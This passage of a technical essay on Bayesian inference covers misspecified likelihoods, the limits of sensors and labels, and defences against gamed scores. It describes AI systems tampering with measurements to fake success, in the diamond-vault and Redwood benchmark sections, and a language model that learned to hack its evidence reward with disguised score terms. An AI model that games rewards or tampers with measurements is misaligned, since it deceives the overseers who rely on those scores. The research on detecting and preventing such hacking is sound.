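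Labels can attach names to latents that geometry doesn't cover. One reliable label is enough to show whether cans and boxes have been swapped. With ten kinds of object, there are about 3.6 million ways to assign the names, but one labelled picture of each kind is enough to identify the right assignment if the decoder already keeps the kinds apart. If the decoder mixes them, as in the example with the 0.9 prior, many more labels are needed. Marconato and colleagues report that reasoning shortcuts are difficult to detect or prevent without labels for the concepts themselves, and that such labels are usually unavailable.

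Training on a second task can sometimes rule out some of the unintended meanings. Suppose the car also trains on emergencies, in which it may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians, and it recognises emergencies correctly. Only one combination of symbols is now acceptable for a red light alone, while two are acceptable for a pedestrian, with or without a red light. This reduces the 27 mappings to four, and `pedestrian` has its intended meaning in all of them. The meaning of `red_light` is still open when a pedestrian is present. Marconato and colleagues review many other remedies, but say that finding an effective one that doesn't require extensive labelling remains an open problem.

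Ordinary labels don't settle whether `can` means a real can or anything that looks like one. Ten thousand labelled pictures would fit both meanings if none of them showed a photograph of a can. The labels need to come from someone who knows more than the picture shows. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then report what really happened. This rules out a reporter that copies a naive observer, but they argue that the reporter might still learn to predict what a very careful person would conclude from the video. Such a reporter would fail on any tampering that no person would understand.

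### Several sensors and interventions

Another sensor can help distinguish between two explanations. Suppose a scale under the shelf has a 0.9 probability of giving a reading in the range expected for a can if a can is there, and a 0.05 probability if a box stands behind a photograph. A reading in that range multiplies the odds in favor of the can by 18, from 50:1 to 900:1.

The gain depends on the two sensors failing independently, which Dalrymple and colleagues also require of redundant sensors. Someone who sets up a photograph to deceive the system can also adjust the weight on the shelf. If the weight always matches the photograph, the correct odds remain 50 to 1, but a program that assumes independent errors reports 900 to 1.

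Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "measurement tampering" for cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements to create the appearance of success. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets to test ways of detecting it. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted set of examples, people understand the situation well enough to rule out tampering. In the rest, tampering sometimes happens, but the examples where it does are not labelled. When every measurement is positive, the detector must determine whether the outcome was real. The researchers saw considerable room for improvement in the detection methods.

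Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI system that guards it. Extra views also don't establish which name belongs to which latent variable. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) points out that each view may identify the latents only up to its own permutation and scaling.

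Interventions offer a more direct test. Someone can put a can on the shelf, replace it with a box, and check whether `object` changes while `position` and `brightness` stay the same. The person supplies the names, based on what they know they changed. Without that knowledge, the mathematical results still allow the latents to be permuted. The results also depend on assumptions about what each intervention affects. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) warns that identifying a causal model doesn't guarantee that it represents the effects of interventions correctly.

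An intervention can also reveal the photograph. If someone removes whatever is on the shelf and the camera still shows a can, the picture wasn't of the shelf. But a screen in front of the camera would pass this test if it switched to an image of an empty shelf whenever someone removed the object. Detecting the screen would take a test that its designer hadn't anticipated, or a person who walks over and looks.

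## Likelihoods that are wrong or can be gamed

The last premise is that the likelihood describes the world correctly and is hard to game. Even if `can` means a can and `box` means a box, the program may be wrong about how often each one produces a given picture. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that almost every model in use is misspecified. More data makes a poor prior matter less, but it generally doesn't help with a wrong likelihood.

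### More data and more confidence

Suppose the shelf program looks only at whether a photograph shows a glint. It assumes that a can glints in 70% of photographs and a box in 30%. The shelf holds a box, but a brighter lamp now makes it glint in 55%. If 55 of 100 independent photographs show a glint, the program's odds for the can are (0.7/0.3)⁵⁵ × (0.3/0.7)⁴⁵ = (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. After 200 photographs with the same share of glints, the odds are about 23 million to 1.

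Neither 70% nor 30% is right, but 70% is closer in KL divergence, at 0.050 nats per photograph compared with 0.135. In general, if g is the real distribution of the data and θ stands for the model's unknowns, the posterior settles on the θ that minimises

KL( g(x) ‖ p(x|θ) ).

Jewson credits this result to Berk (1966) and to later work by Kleijn and van der Vaart, among others. A misspecified model also makes the spread of the posterior unreliable. With a correct model and plenty of data, a 95% interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments, but with a misspecified model it may not contain even the closest value that often.

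The theorem's conditions can fail in simple problems. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied linear regression with a model that assumes all data points are equally noisy, when some were noisier than others. As the sample grew, the posterior kept moving to more complicated models.

A wrong likelihood can also distort latents that people want to interpret. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, simulated data from two lopsided groups and fitted a model that assumes symmetrical, bell-shaped groups. As the amount of data increased, the posterior favoured more groups, because several symmetrical groups can imitate a lopsided one. The model fitted the data well, but its groups no longer corresponded to the two real ones.

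### Thirty frames of the same picture

A more ordinary error is to treat the noise in each video frame as independent. Suppose each frame favours "box" by 1.2 to 1, and the system receives 30 frames in one second. The program multiplies the ratios and gets 1.2³⁰, or 237 to 1. But nothing on the shelf has moved and the frames are nearly identical, so the right figure is close to 1.2 to 1. With equal priors, the program reports a 99.6% probability of a box when it should report about 55%. After ten seconds, its odds are about 6 × 10²³ to 1.

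This matters even if the frames aren't identical. If the errors are Gaussian with correlation ρ between each pair of frames, n frames contain as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation between frames | Equivalent independent frames | Correct odds for "box" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 237 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be easy to overlook, yet it lowers the odds from 237 to about 4.

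### Weakening the likelihood

One remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

p_w(z|x) ∝ p(z) p(x|z)^w.

This is a tempered posterior. The tempering described earlier also uses a power, but that power rises to 1 by the end of the calculation, while this one stays below 1. With w = 1/30, the thirty frames count as one and the odds return to 1.2 to 1. However, tempering also discounts evidence that is independent. If someone moves the camera between frames so that the errors are independent, the correct odds are 237 to 1, but the tempered system still gives 1.2 to 1.

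As with the biased scores for long texts, tempering can't reverse a wrong ranking when the priors are equal. With w = 0.1, the 100 glint photographs still favour the can, by 2.3 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1.

Someone also has to choose w. Grünwald and van Ommen propose SafeBayes, which learns w from the data, and found its results on their regression problem encouraging. Jewson describes other methods, some of which choose w so that intervals contain the target value as often as they should in repeated experiments. In general, though, a single power can't correct the uncertainty about every latent at once.

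Miller and Dunson derive a similar correction from an explicit assumption about the error. They suppose that ideal data would follow the model exactly and that the real data are a slightly corrupted version. Instead of conditioning on the data received, they condition on the ideal data being close to it, and call the result a coarsened posterior. When KL divergence measures closeness, this is approximately a tempered posterior in which n observations count as

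n′ = 1/(1/n + 1/α),

so they never count as more than α, however many arrive.

They illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair. To tolerate errors of about 0.02 in the share of heads, they set α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. Suppose the coin is fair but recording errors produce 51% heads in 100,000 tosses. With even prior odds, their formulas give odds of about 1.9 million to 1 against a fair coin under the ordinary posterior, but a 96% probability that the coin is fair under the coarsened posterior. If the share of heads is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the odds against a fair coin are about 260 to 1 even under the coarsened posterior.

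But the coarsened posterior never becomes certain, and Miller and Dunson acknowledge that it can be too vague if the model is better than expected. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020), which applies the method to measurements of blood cells, points out that the choice of how to measure closeness determines which kinds of deviation the method tolerates.

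Extreme observations need a different remedy. A Gaussian pixel model with a standard deviation of 0.01 subtracts 1,250 nats from the log-likelihood for a single pixel that is wrong by 0.5, so one damaged pixel can outweigh everything else in the picture. Distributions that give large errors more probability reduce this effect, as the outlier term in 3DP3 did. One can also replace the log-likelihood with a loss function that limits the penalty, but Jewson warns that a loss function has no natural scale. Doubling the loss leaves the best explanation unchanged but makes the posterior more confident, so someone has to calibrate the scale.

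### Checking the model's predictions

A posterior predictive check tests the likelihood more directly. The tester draws latents from the posterior, simulates new data from them, and compares some feature of the simulated and real data. In the glint example, the posterior is almost certain of a can, so the simulations show about 70 glints per 100 photographs. Only about 0.1% of them show 55 or fewer. The check therefore reveals that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the lamp as the cause or the object as a box.

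The result of the check depends on which feature the tester compares. For the video, comparing average brightness will probably show nothing unusual, but comparing each frame with the next will show the problem immediately, because each simulated frame has fresh noise while the real frames barely change. The tester has to suspect the right kind of error, or try many features and accept some false alarms. The model also passes too easily because it has already been fitted to the data it is tested on.

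*RefineStat* (2025) describes a system that automates part of this work. A small language model writes a probabilistic program, the system runs statistical diagnostics on it, and if the results are poor, the language model rewrites the prior or the likelihood. This can fix mistakes in the program. But when a system rewrites a program until it passes, passing is weaker evidence that the program is right, because the search may have found a wrong program that passes the diagnostics.

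### Searching for the likelihood's mistakes

The same problem arises when a system searches for the explanation with the highest score. Suppose the renderer has a bug that affects one in a million of a box's possible arrangements. Any arrangement of a can has a relative likelihood of 1, an ordinary arrangement of a box has 0.1, and a faulty one has 1,000. The can and the box have equal priors, as do all the arrangements of each.

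The bug barely affects exact inference. The faulty arrangement adds 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 to the average likelihood of a box, which rises from 0.1 to 0.101. The posterior probability of a box rises from 9.1% to 9.2%. A network that proposes the faulty arrangement in half of its draws doesn't change this, because the importance weights correct for how often the network proposes it.

A search for the highest score returns the faulty arrangement once it finds it, and more computation makes finding it more likely. When best-of-N draws its proposals from the prior, the chance of finding it is 0.05% with 1,000 draws and 99.3% with ten million. A network trained by reinforcement learning to propose high-scoring explanations could find it much sooner. 3DNEL's search, which moves only when the score improves, has the same weakness.

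Jewson's review contains a formula that explains the difference. The posterior is the distribution q that minimises

E over q(z) of [ −log p(x|z) ] + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term rewards a high likelihood, and the second penalises q for concentrating on a small part of the prior. Putting all the probability on the faulty arrangement gives −6.9 for the first term and 14.5 for the second, or 7.6 in total. Spreading it over the arrangements of a can gives 0 and 0.7, which is much better because the aim is to minimise the total. A system that only maximises the likelihood drops the second term. Inference compilation doesn't create this pressure, because its training doesn't reward a high score.

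Faithful sampling protects against the bug only if the arrangement is rare enough to offset the error in its likelihood. If the faulty arrangement had a likelihood of 100 million instead of 1,000, the exact posterior for a box would be 99%. That error is about 21 nats relative to an ordinary box, whereas a slight brightness mismatch in the earlier pixel example lowered the log-likelihood by 20,000 nats. A weak proposer might never find such an arrangement, so improving the proposer can make the answer worse while bringing it closer to the model's posterior.

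### When the network writes the model

Besides proposing explanations, the network in some systems also writes the probabilistic program, as Codex did for the tug-of-war tournament. A natural way to compare such programs is by their evidence. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model trained with the evidence as its reward can learn to game it.

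In any real probability model, the evidence Z(y) for data y must add up to 1 over every possible y (for continuous data, the sum is an integral). By their definition, a program hacks the likelihood if the evidence it reports has a total other than 1 for at least one setting of its inputs.

Three coin flips have eight possible results. A valid program with a uniform prior on the coin's bias gives 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails and 1/12 to each of the other six, which adds up to 1. Suppose someone adds a line that increases the log score by 9.21, whatever the flips were. This multiplies every probability, and therefore the total, by about 10,000, but the program predicts the flips no better than before.

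This constant raises the score of every bias equally, so it distorts comparisons between programs but not the posterior for the coin's bias. Other exploits distort the posterior too. One program added a bonus of −10 log(p + 0.000001), where p is the probability of heads. The bonus is about 7 nats at p = 0.5 and 69 nats at p = 0.001, so it favours a coin that almost never lands heads, regardless of the data.

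In the main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programming. For each prompt they drew a coin's bias at random, flipped the coin three times, and scored 160 programs on those flips. Each training step used five prompts, or 800 programs. The reward was the program's log evidence, which they estimated by sequential Monte Carlo with 500 particles and capped at 20. The training method, GRPO, makes programs more likely when their reward is above the average for their prompt.

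A legitimate program can't score above 0, because no result of the coin flips has a probability above 1. The hacked outliers scored between 7 and 20 nats. A score of 20 corresponds to a "probability" of about 485 million for a single result.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with `pm.Potential` | 804 | 606 |
| Programs with a reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
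| Programs at the cap of 20 | 5 | 12 |

`pm.Potential` is a PyMC command that adds any number to the log score. Every program with a reward above 3 used this kind of addition, sometimes under a name such as "regularisation" that made the addition look like normal statistical practice. The researchers also checked samples of five to ten programs every five steps by adding up the evidence for all eight results. In both runs, one of the eight programs checked by step 5 failed.

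That check can catch programs that the reward doesn't expose. A program that reads the flips first and then predicts exactly what it read gives each of the eight results a probability of 1. These add up to 8, but the program's reward is 0, which looks legitimate. One of the generated programs did compute the coin's bias from the flips before scoring them.

The experiment clearly shows that these programs occur and earn high rewards, but it is weaker evidence that training made them common. The prompt listed `pm.Potential` among the permitted commands, and one exploit appeared at step 0, presumably before training had changed the network. Only 0.3% of valid programs had rewards above 0. Karwowski and colleagues compare the 4.6% and 3.6% of valid programs that used `pm.Potential` with an exploit rate of 0.8% in untrained models, but that 0.8% comes from seven other models and a broader test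 for exploits.

They also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write regression programs in Stan, another probabilistic programming language. One program added the squares of its prediction errors to the score, so worse predictions scored higher. Its score was 1,842, compared with an average of about −3. But the share of groups containing hacked programs did not clearly increase over 200 steps. The network's output became repetitive, and the researchers couldn't reliably get the network to learn the exploits through training. The prompts may again have contributed to the hacking, since one example program scored the same data twice and a later exploit closely resembles it.

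### Rules that keep the total at one

Karwowski and colleagues propose preventing these exploits through the programming language. They define a small language with three restrictions:

1. A program must use each data point exactly once, in an `observe` instruction. It can't read the value before then, but can use it freely afterwards.
2. A program can't add arbitrary numbers to the score.
3. A program can score data only with proper probability distributions, and can't add two densities together. (A weighted mixture is allowed, because its weights add up to 1.)

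They prove, by working through the program's structure, that every program in this language has a total of exactly 1. With two data points, the evidence has the form q(y₁) q(y₂|y₁). For any y₁, the second factor adds up to 1 over all values of y₂, because the program must score y₂ once with a proper distribution. The remaining factor, q(y₁), adds up to 1 for the same reason. The same step applies to each additional data point in longer programs. If a program chooses between two branches at random, both must score the same data, so the result is a weighted average of two totals of 1.

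The proof makes the reward meaningful again, because the program with the highest average score on new data is then the one closest to the real distribution. If h is that distribution, a program's average score is a constant minus KL(h‖q), the same divergence that determines where a misspecified posterior concentrates.

SafePyMC approximates these rules for PyMC. It examines a finished model and rejects it if it contains added score terms, custom densities or observations that don't come from the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits that the researchers had selected from the highest-scoring programs, and accepted the one honest program they tried. In a larger check of 37,339 programs, it rejected all 116 with rewards above 0. The researchers don't report how many honest programs it rejected. It can't catch every exploit, because Python code can alter almost anything while it runs.

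Stan's syntax is more restricted, so its programs are easier to check before they run. SafeStan requires every data point and every parameter to have exactly one built-in distribution. To estimate how many existing Stan models could meet this requirement, the researchers had a language model translate 1,163 of them, then ran both versions to confirm that the results matched. No change was needed for 315 models and only mechanical changes for 406, so 62% were compatible. The most common obstacle was a flat prior over an infinite range, which isn't a probability distribution. The researchers estimate that adding wide but proper priors and a built-in mixture command would raise compatibility to 79.5%.

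Evidence that these checks work during training is limited. In a run of 12 steps and 4,800 programs, a filter that included a lighter version of SafeStan penalised eight programs, five of which only mentioned `pm.Potential` in a comment. Across a selected set of runs, 11 of 961 sampled programs failed the eight-result check without a filter, and none of 638 failed with one. At the unfiltered rate, about seven of the 638 would have failed. This difference is encouraging, but the runs weren't a controlled comparison. Karwowski and colleagues say in the abstract of their conference version that SafeStan suppresses likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

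### Normalised and still false

A program whose probabilities total 1 describes a possible world, but not necessarily the real one. A program that receives one frame and scores it 30 times breaks the first rule, so SafeStan would reject it. A program that receives 30 near-identical frames and treats them as independent satisfies all three rules, but both programs give odds of 237 to 1.

The rules also allow any proper prior. A hostile author could give `can` a prior of 0.999999, and the program would still be normalised. Scoring it on new data would expose the bad prior if the pictures clearly distinguished cans from boxes, but not if they fitted both equally well. The data must also be new to the author, who could otherwise write a program that puts all its probability on the three flips already seen and scores 0, the highest score a normalised program can get.

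*ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a post on Anthropic's blog by researchers in Tübingen about AI systems that build scientific models. The researchers warn that a model can reproduce observations without having the right mechanism. They suggest keeping several models that fit the data and comparing what each predicts after an intervention. A prediction is more credible if the models agree on it, and an experiment is needed where they disagree. For the shelf, one could compare their predictions of the reading on a scale or the view from a second camera at the side. But if one network wrote all the models, they may agree only because they share a mistake.

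Karwowski and colleagues leave for future work likelihoods that can't be calculated exactly, including those from deep generative models. They expect these to create new ways to cheat, since a program could exploit errors in the estimate of the evidence. With the one-in-a-million proposer, for example, about one run in a thousand estimated the evidence at 40 instead of 0.05. A search that evaluates 1,000 equivalent programs this way has a 63% chance of getting at least one such estimate. If it keeps the highest score, it will then choose a program whose evidence it has overestimated by a factor of 800 or more, even though every program obeys the rules.
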